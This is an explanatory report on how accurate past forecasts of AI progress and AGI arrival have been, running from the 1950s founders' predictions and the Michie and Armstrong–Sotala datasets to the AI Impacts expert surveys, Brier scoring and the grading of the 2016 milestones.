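# How the track record of AI forecasts should bear on estimates of the distance to AGI

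## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Researchers have predicted its arrival since the 1950s, and economists, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies later joined them. They have also predicted many lesser milestones, such as when a computer would win at chess or a car would drive itself. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Some forecasts were too early, meaning that the date passed before the event happened, and others were too late. Governments and companies now plan around estimates of the distance to AGI, so it matters how accurate the earlier estimates were.

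### Two readings of the record

One common view is that AI has always been overhyped. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many such predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, examined the lesson people draw from them, which is that the field is prone to repeated hype and today's projections are probably too early as well. People who forecast AGI have also mostly chosen to work on it or worry about it, which may bias them toward early dates. And they can mistake progress on one problem for progress on all of them, as some of the first AI researchers did when they supposed that fully understanding chess would mean understanding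 thinking. Anyone persuaded by these arguments should discount claims that AGI is near.

The opposite view is that the claims to discount are those that put AGI far away, because forecasters, including those who expect fast progress, have repeatedly underestimated AI in recent years. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median expert answered 3.4 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a similar forecast, made in mid-January, that already looked clearly too low by early March. In November, Lifland,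 Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4% to a speedup that large by that date.

The same forecaster can hold both views at different times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in 2021 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2060, after allowing for AI enthusiasts' bias toward near dates. In July 2022, Lifland moved the date to about 2050, having "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge.

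### Tests, use and AGI itself

Part of the disagreement comes from lumping together forecasts of different things. Forecasts of scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, are the easiest to check. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, so a forecast of the 2023 score could be checked against the result. Forecasts of milestones, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, are nearly as easy to check. Scores are harder to interpret, because developers may train their systems toward a popular test, or the questions may leak into the training data. In either case, the score rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

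Forecasts of AI's use in the world have to account for people as much as for the technology, because employers have to reorganize work, regulators have to approve products, and somebody has to pay. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, give the example of electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. They warn that software can spread much faster. But a capability can still exist well before it is widely used, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

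METR's time horizon falls between a test score and an estimate of useful work. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a professional five hours, though the AI may finish in minutes. The same system's 80% horizon is shorter, because it succeeds reliably only on easier work, so a time horizon means little without its percentage. Sarma and colleagues report that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace toward the end. Forecasters like the measure because they can extend its trend, but they cannot easily say which time horizon corresponds to the ability they are forecasting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) want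 to know when an AI company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI ones, and they doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to that point.

People often use "AGI" to mean different events. Two definitions matter most for the track record. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a different threshold.

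| | HLMI | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, including physical ones | Economically useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 levels |
| Share of tasks | All | At least 90% |
| Cost | Less than human workers | At most five times equivalent human labor |
| Availability | Feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it | On the market |

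A commercial system that did all office work superbly, but at three times the cost of human staff, would count as AGI for the panel. It would not count as HLMI, because it would cost too much and could not wire a house, which the surveyed researchers expected AI to be unable to do for another 17 years. Other forecasters use other definitions. The AI Futures Project usually means AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the short form of its definition sets no limit on price.

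The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades even when the event is nearly the same. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of their respondents about HLMI and 774 about the "full automation of labor," which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The researchers do not know why. Perhaps it mattered that the second group had first thought about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, or that only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The 69-year gap is far larger than the change most arguments about AI progress would make to anyone's estimate. This sensitivity to wording also makes it risky to compare dates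 from different sources. The panel's AGI looks easier to achieve than HLMI in most respects, yet its experts' median date is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

### Dates as probabilities

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, and a single date summarizes that spread. Two common summaries are the median, the date by which the event is as likely to have happened as not, and the mode, the most likely year.

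In AGI forecasts, the most likely year (the mode) usually comes before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over the following decades and a small chance that it never arrives. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. The median is later because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed almost without limit, which gives the forecast a long tail of late dates. This forecaster also thinks it 80% likely that AGI will not arrive in 2027, so its failure to arrive that year would be very weak evidence against the forecast.

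Newspapers have mixed up modes and medians when reporting AI forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes its makers during 2027, their modal year. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group published new estimates, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old mode with a figure based on medians, which made the change in the forecasts look bigger than it was.

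Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents to give years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half to give probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that allows for a long late tail, to each person's three answers and then averaged everyone's curves. The 2047 date is where that average curve crosses 50%. For HLMI, the median was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the survey combines them with equal weight. A headline date from such a survey therefore depends partly on how the researchers posed the question, and a change of two or three years between surveys is meaningful only if the method stayed the same.

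### Keeping score

A forecaster's probabilities can be checked for calibration over many settled questions. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events given an 80% chance will have happened. A single outcome can't show that a probability was right, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. No forecasts of AGI have been settled, and Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to it. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives the local average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

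The usual remedy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. These squares are averaged over all the questions, and a lower score is better. For example, if a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by December, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the system passes and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it fails. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better to do that.

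Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If events have a true chance *p* of happening and the forecaster always states *q*, the score will average (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is due to luck, which no skill can remove. The first is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance, so exaggerating worsens the score in the long run. A forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.16 if the true chance is 80%, but 0.34 if it is 50%, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The luck term also varies with the questions, so scores of 0.15 in one tournament and 0.20 in another don't show which group forecast better.

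The Brier score does not, however, show whether a forecaster expected too much progress or too little. A forecaster who gives 80% to an advance that doesn't happen scores 0.64, and so does one who gives 20% to an advance that does. For a forecast that lays out a whole path, the pace multiplier shows the direction of the error. It is the actual speed of progress divided by the speed the forecast implied. Suppose somebody predicts that a test score will climb from 40% to 60% within a year, and it reaches 50%. The score rose 10 points instead of 20, so the multiplier is 0.5. If the same person had forecast AGI in four years, and everything continued at half the forecast speed, the corrected distance would be eight years.

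That "if" matters a lot, since progress may speed up or slow down. The multiplier also depends on how the predictions are averaged. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades 15 individual predictions, seven of which concern computing power. Averaging by category put the multiplier between 0.58 and 0.66, while counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group preferred the lower figures, arguing that the others gave computing power too much weight, but a grader with different priorities could defend the higher ones.

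### Which forecasts can be graded

A forecast is worth grading if it names a checkable event, gives a date or a probability, and has at least partly come due. The forecasts in the following sections meet those conditions about as well as any, and they come both from people who expected too much and from people who expected too little. The founders' predictions of 1957 to 1973 come first because people who say AI has always been overhyped rely on them most. Surveys since 2016 have asked large groups of AI researchers many of the same questions repeatedly. Forecasting tournaments and panels, including the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, give explicit probabilities for test scores. *AI 2027* argues for a near date in enough detail to be checked piece by piece. Predictions about driverless cars, radiologists and written code concern AI's use at work,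 which high test scores do little to establish. The final group consists of predictions about what AI would not be able to do, often made as confidently as Simon's prediction about chess.

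## The founders' predictions, 1957 to 1973, and the claim that AGI is always twenty years away

The best-known early predictions came from Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and I.J. Good. Simon and Minsky took part in the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where the field got its name, and Good had worked at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking center. The table draws on Muehlhauser's study.

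| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| 1959 | Good | Somebody will build "a really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Did not happen |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be able to do any human work | 1980 | Did not happen |
| 1962 | Good | Machines will design better machines, and science will advance explosively | 1978 | Did not happen |
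| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | "Within a generation," so by the 1990s | Did not happen |
| 1970 | Good | A machine will far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | 1984–2004 | Did not happen |

All six predictions were too early. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long as he allowed, coming true when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, so its pace multiplier is 0.25. The broader predictions have not yet come true, so they give only an upper limit on the multiplier. If the machines that Good expected in 1978 arrived next year, they would have taken 65 years instead of 16, for a multiplier of about 0.25.

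Only Good gave a margin of error. Good's 1959 estimate, conditional on the machine being built within a century, was 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2." The 1970 estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. Both ranges passed without such a machine, so Good was too confident as well as too early. Good also kept changing the date, putting the machine 20 years away in 1959, 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. This is roughly what people have in mind when they joke that AGI is always twenty years away.

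### The quotations in context

People often quote Simon's 1960 sentence that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do" as a forecast of AGI by 1980. Muehlhauser is unsure about this reading, because the sentence comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the principle that people and machines will each do the work where they have the greatest relative edge, even if machines are better at everything. Simon expected people to keep the jobs that require adapting flexibly to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some problem solving and face-to-face service.

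Simon wrote that machines would be technologically capable of doing all the work people do by 1980, and they weren't. The forecast was wrong even if comparative advantage would have kept people employed, because comparative advantage determines who ends up doing a job, not who is able to do it. Simon was not predicting mass unemployment, and his forecast was not quite a prediction of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task.

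The most extravagant prediction of the period may never have been made. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that AI would match an ordinary person in three to eight years and reach genius level a few months later. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called the quotation "made up" in a 1997 book. Darrach was certainly careless. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald," and described Shakey as fit to explore the moon for months on its own, when the robot could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach interviewed, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

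Minsky's denial isn't conclusive either. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking for a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later claimed to have thought at the time that AI might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981. The quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast, but dropping it changes little because the 1967 prediction comes from Minsky's own book.

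### What other researchers expected

Some people who worked on computers were less optimistic than Simon, Good and Minsky. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. John McCarthy, who had organized the Dartmouth workshop, objected that Pierce's picture was static and already out of date. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

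Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another Dartmouth participant, thought Pierce's position very sound. He suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a different kind of computer, one in which no single component had a simple, describable job. Two years later, he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future," if they ever came. Muehlhauser points out that most early publications in the field gave no date, and that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The published predictions may therefore make early researchers look more hopeful than they were.

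The first known survey supports the same conclusion. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. One question asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50. Michie had first tried the questionnaire at a small conference on Lake Como in June 1972, handing it out on the first day and again on the last, according to Powell's archival history, *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023).

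Judging by the 1972 answers, the field did not think AGI was imminent. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that the median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was typically thirty or forty. In 2015, nearly three quarters of the 1972 answers had not yet been proved wrong. Respondents who answered fifty years expected AGI by 2022, so about six in ten of all respondents have now turned out to be too early, while the rest may still be right.

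The survey was crude. It seems to have offered only about five choices, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AGI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. It had no question about how confident people were. It also took place sixteen years after Dartmouth, when a good deal had already gone wrong, so it can't show what the same people would have answered in 1957.

The early public predictions were unusually short. In a collection of public predictions of human-level AI kept by the research group AI Impacts, the median distance is 30 years, and all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than that. If those six were typical of the collection, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would be 1.6%, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports. Part of the gap between the founders and the 1972 respondents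 may come from who chooses to speak publicly. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, so a field's most quoted predictions will tend to be earlier than those of the field as a whole.

### Why the founders were too early

The founders had reasons for their dates, and the best known was chess. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck later recalled that the first generation of researchers believed a few principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to everything. They weren't troubled by the obvious objection that plenty of brilliant chess players are unexceptional at other things.

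Michie's article explains how the game-playing programs worked. A program looked ahead as many moves as it could, scored the resulting positions with a rough formula, and then reasoned backward, assuming each side would choose its best move. But if each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 729 million of six. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and Michie wrote that almost the whole craft of AI consisted of fighting it.

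Researchers' main remedy was to give a program knowledge of its subject. A program called DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules from instrument readings, and on some classes of compound it did better than postdoctoral chemists. For one ether, the chemical formula allowed 11,428,365 different structures. DENDRAL's rules of chemistry and a mass spectrum reduced these to 22,366, and one further measurement reduced them to a single candidate. But people had to supply the rules, which were no use outside chemistry.

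Understanding ordinary language takes far more knowledge than that. Suppose city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If the reason is instead that "they advocated revolution," then "they" means the women. Michie, who took the example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, concluded that a translation program might need to know anything the writer of a text knew, which is more than anyone could write down as rules.

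A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, named the underlying mistake the "first-step fallacy." People commit it when they see a simple program work and conclude that more of the same will lead to a useful machine that thinks. The founders' programs worked on small problems with clear rules. The founders erred by using the progress from nothing to these small successes to estimate how far they still had to go.

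They also misjudged which tasks were hard. Apollo's guidance computer could steer a spacecraft to the Moon and back because a few equations describe everything that matters on the trip. Michie thought it would be much harder to build a machine that could go to the tobacconist and back, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. People don't notice the difficulty because a lifetime of practice has made them expert at getting around. Even Michie, who saw this difficulty, wrote that complete working models of the most primitive kind "now seem not very far off." In the same article, he called inductive generalization, the ability to draw general rules from examples, the most interesting and least understood part of intelligence.

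### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a more thorough criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that AI programs did well on simple problems and then stalled because they relied on explicit rules and search, whereas people grasp what matters in a situation without checking every possibility. AI researchers barely replied, and often misstated his argument when they did. Muehlhauser expected to side with them, but after reading the report decided that Dreyfus had been "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons." In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh also thought that Dreyfus had been right on many points.

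Dreyfus made an error of wording that matters for forecasting. In the report, he often declares something impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applies only to a computer programmed by the methods of the 1960s. Read literally, the claim is false, because the systems that now translate languages and hold conversations run on digital computers. They learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules, so they are not the kind of program Dreyfus examined. Other sceptics have since made the same mistake of concluding that no machine will ever do what current methods can't.

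Muehlhauser imagined making a forecast in the 1960s to see whether anybody could have known then that the founders were too early. After fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to enthusiasts, Muehlhauser might well have believed Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, a view closer to Shannon's seemed likely, especially once Dreyfus's report was available. This is a guess made with hindsight. The critics also varied in quality, and a funder in 1965 would have had to work out that Dreyfus was worth listening to and the librarian Mortimer Taube was not. Taube had argued in 1961 that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because a brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, and a machine might be too.

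### The funding cuts and the 1980s boom

Governments lost patience in stages. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text or was likely to soon. The US government then cancelled all its funding for the field. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks, which are programs loosely modeled on brain cells, could not perform certain tasks. Funding for research on them almost disappeared.

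Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a review from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on fluid dynamics. According to Powell, Lighthill recommended moving money away from "building robots" and toward industrial and biomedical uses, and was especially critical of Michie's research. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the review and several responses, including one from Michie. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also cut its AI spending at about this time.

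Many histories call this the first AI winter, but the computer scientist Nils Nilsson remembered the decade from 1975 as "boomtimes," and Powell considers the label simplistic. The cuts are poor evidence about how close AGI was. Most of the researchers in Michie's poll had put it more than 20 years away before Lighthill's review appeared in print, so the review did not cause their caution. And today's leading AI systems developed from the neural networks that funders gave up on after 1969. The funders were right that progress had been disappointing, but they could infer little from that about which methods would eventually work.

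By the early 1980s, AI was attracting a lot of money again, this time for expert systems, which apply rules gathered from specialists to one narrow job. One such program, R1, configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company about $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. This boom matters to the argument about overhype because, if its backers expected AGI, the field repeated the founders' mistake.

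Muehlhauser thinks most of them did not. One sign is that the field's leaders were warning against exaggeration while the boom was still growing. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers worried that expectations were too high. The press was also fairly careful. The 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but then described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

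Dated predictions of human-level AI were scarce, too. The collection that Muehlhauser used contains only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men based their predictions on when computers would match the brain's processing power, which had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser admits that the evidence is mixed. In 1981, for example, Japan announced a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers." The collection also has problems, so the count of three may be unreliable. Still, forecasters in the 1980s seem to have been wrong about a product more than wrong about AGI for a second time.

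### Testing "always twenty years away"

To check the joke that AGI is always twenty years away, two researchers gathered 257 published predictions about AI for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used this collection. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range and the named year when a forecaster gave it a 50% chance.

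The method involves some guesswork. AI Impacts gives the example of one person saying that AI will come "in about 100 years" and another saying "within about 100 years." They probably mean much the same thing, but taking midpoints can put their predictions fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted AI 15 to 25 years ahead. They counted 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%) that fell 16 to 25 years in the future, and called this cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. But about two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and experts commonly differed from one another by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of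 the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Its "expert authority" column recorded how somebody had justified a prediction, and exactly 62 entries carried that label. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline prediction data* that the non-experts also included Armstrong, for a 2007 prediction of AI in 2207.

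Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' occupations, and this time the groups differed. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% predicted it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everybody else. These groups are small, so the percentages are rough. They suggest that people who have made AGI their career give earlier dates than other AI researchers, though they can't show which group is right.

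Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but stood by the broader conclusion that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive. The experts still contradicted one another, and many of their predicted dates had already passed. Psychologists had also found that people develop good judgment mainly on tasks with quick and regular feedback, which nobody gets from predicting AGI. The disagreement is probably the strongest of these points, because if one expert says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one of them must be badly wrong. This is a reason to be less sure of any date, but not to choose a later one.

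Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the whole set, found them similar, and inferred that recent predictions probably shared the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. The failed predictions in any such collection will be mostly short-range ones, because long-range ones have not had time to fail. Suppose that three people in 1990 predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012 the first two predictions would have failed, but the third would not yet be due. A fair test compares all the older predictions with all the newer ones. AI Impacts did this, splitting the collection at 2000, and found the two groups much alike.

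That is the best evidence for the joke, because people who give the same distances decade after decade may not be learning anything from the passage of time. But AI Impacts also notes that a reasonable forecaster could do the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI depends on an unpredictable discovery, with a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it fails to arrive for 20 years is 0.966^20, which is almost exactly one half, so the median is 20 years away. If AGI has not arrived 20 years later and the forecaster, rightly or wrongly, still believes in 3.4% a year, the median will be 20 years away again.

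The collection is a poor sample of what people have thought since the 1950s. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not about general AI, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. Muehlhauser sorted these into four groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. The 29 is probably a slip for 19, which would bring the total to 65 and match Muehlhauser's statement that the first three groups make up about 70% of it.

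With the smaller number, the futurists and Kruel's interviewees supply 41 of the 65 predictions. The two groups are connected, since most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the circle of futurists. The people who compiled the original list were also working for MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that compilers who knew more people in machine learning would have found a different set of predictions. More than a third of the collection comes from one series of interviews, and those 23 answers can show what people expected in 2011 and 2012, but not whether forecasters had been giving the same answer since 1957.

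## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

A survey avoids the main weakness of a collection of public predictions, because the people who run it decide whom to ask. Katja Grace has led the longest series, AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which has run four times. In 2016 and 2022, the group wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 352 replies the first time and 738 the second. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal and received 2,778 replies. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents.

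The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review of the surveys for the magazine *Asterisk*. Non-respondents may hold different views from those who replied. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) examined this possibility in *Forecasting AI Progress*, using a similar survey they ran in 2019. Their respondents had lower citation scores than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities, but the team found no worrying level of bias. Sarma and colleagues still warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

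Every AI Impacts survey that asked about both HLMI and the full automation of labor found a large gap between them, not just the 2023 survey. The years below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Changing the definition itself seems to matter less than this change of wording. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked nearly 300 researchers when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier target than HLMI, because machines could fail at almost a tenth of the tasks and could cost more than people. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2060, and the same method gave 2058 for the 2016 answers about HLMI. The comparison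 is loose, because the two groups answered three years apart and, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, Zhang and colleagues had altered many of the questions. But respondents seem to have had a rough date in mind for human-level AI and given it without weighing the details of the definition.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives only three points on a curve. In 2023, respondents asked to name years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Those asked to name probabilities gave median answers of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. These figures come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts.

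Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points. Adamczewski found that the worst-fitting curves matched two of the answers and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This badly distorts that person's view, but curves that pass through all three points give almost the same combined date.

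The method of combining the curves matters much more. Averaging the years would not work, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers: the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Grace and colleagues instead took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. Adamczewski took the median and merged the answers about HLMI and full automation into a single forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

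The same survey can yield an even-odds date of 2047 or 2073. The later date isn't a correction of the earlier one, because Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median combines the answers better and moderate confidence that merging the two questions is an improvement. One argument for merging them is that the press has reported the HLMI date far more widely than the full-automation date, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

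Both dates conceal wide disagreement. On Adamczewski's curves, a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. A policymaker told only that "AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047" would not learn that many of them consider it nearly impossible by then.

### The thirteen-year jump

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. Between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023, it moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two later surveys, so researchers had good reason to reconsider.

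A change in method doesn't explain the jump. AI Impacts kept the HLMI question the same, and Grace and colleagues found that adding the new conferences and the journal had no notable effect on opinion. The 2023 respondents who had to give probabilities, a format that tends to produce later dates, still put HLMI only 34 years away. The combined 2022 forecast was 37 years, even though it included the format that produces earlier dates.

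Other answers moved much less. The dates for the 32 milestones that both surveys covered came one year closer on average, and eleven of them moved later. The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance went only from 2029 to 2027. Part of the contrast is arithmetic, since a milestone eight years away can't come thirteen years closer. ChatGPT may also have convinced researchers that one general method would keep working long after the nearest milestones. But if respondents had based their HLMI dates on the tasks that machines still had to master, it would be odd for a third of those tasks to move later while HLMI came so much closer.

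Individual researchers may also have been changing their minds while the average stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. In a little over three years, this group's date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be due to chance, but it is about as large as the 2023 jump and in the opposite direction.

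A steady date can be reasonable, because if events go roughly as forecasters expect, the date should stay the same while the distance to it shrinks. Between 2016 and 2022, the distance to HLMI did shrink, from 45 years to about 38. But someone making plans in 2022 could have taken six years of nearly identical answers as a sign that experts had settled on 2060. After one more year of news, their estimate of the remaining distance fell by about a third. An estimate that can move that far in a year is uncertain by much more than a decade.

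### Grading the 2016 milestones

The forecasts of HLMI cannot yet be checked, but many of the milestone forecasts can. In 2016 the researchers estimated when each of 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later. To allow laboratories a year to build what was feasible, Levermore counted a milestone as due if the researchers had expected it to be feasible within five and a half years.

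The researchers had expected about nine of the milestones by then, and Levermore judged that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Levermore also calculated what they would have scored if they had expected every milestone sooner or later.

| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
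| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |

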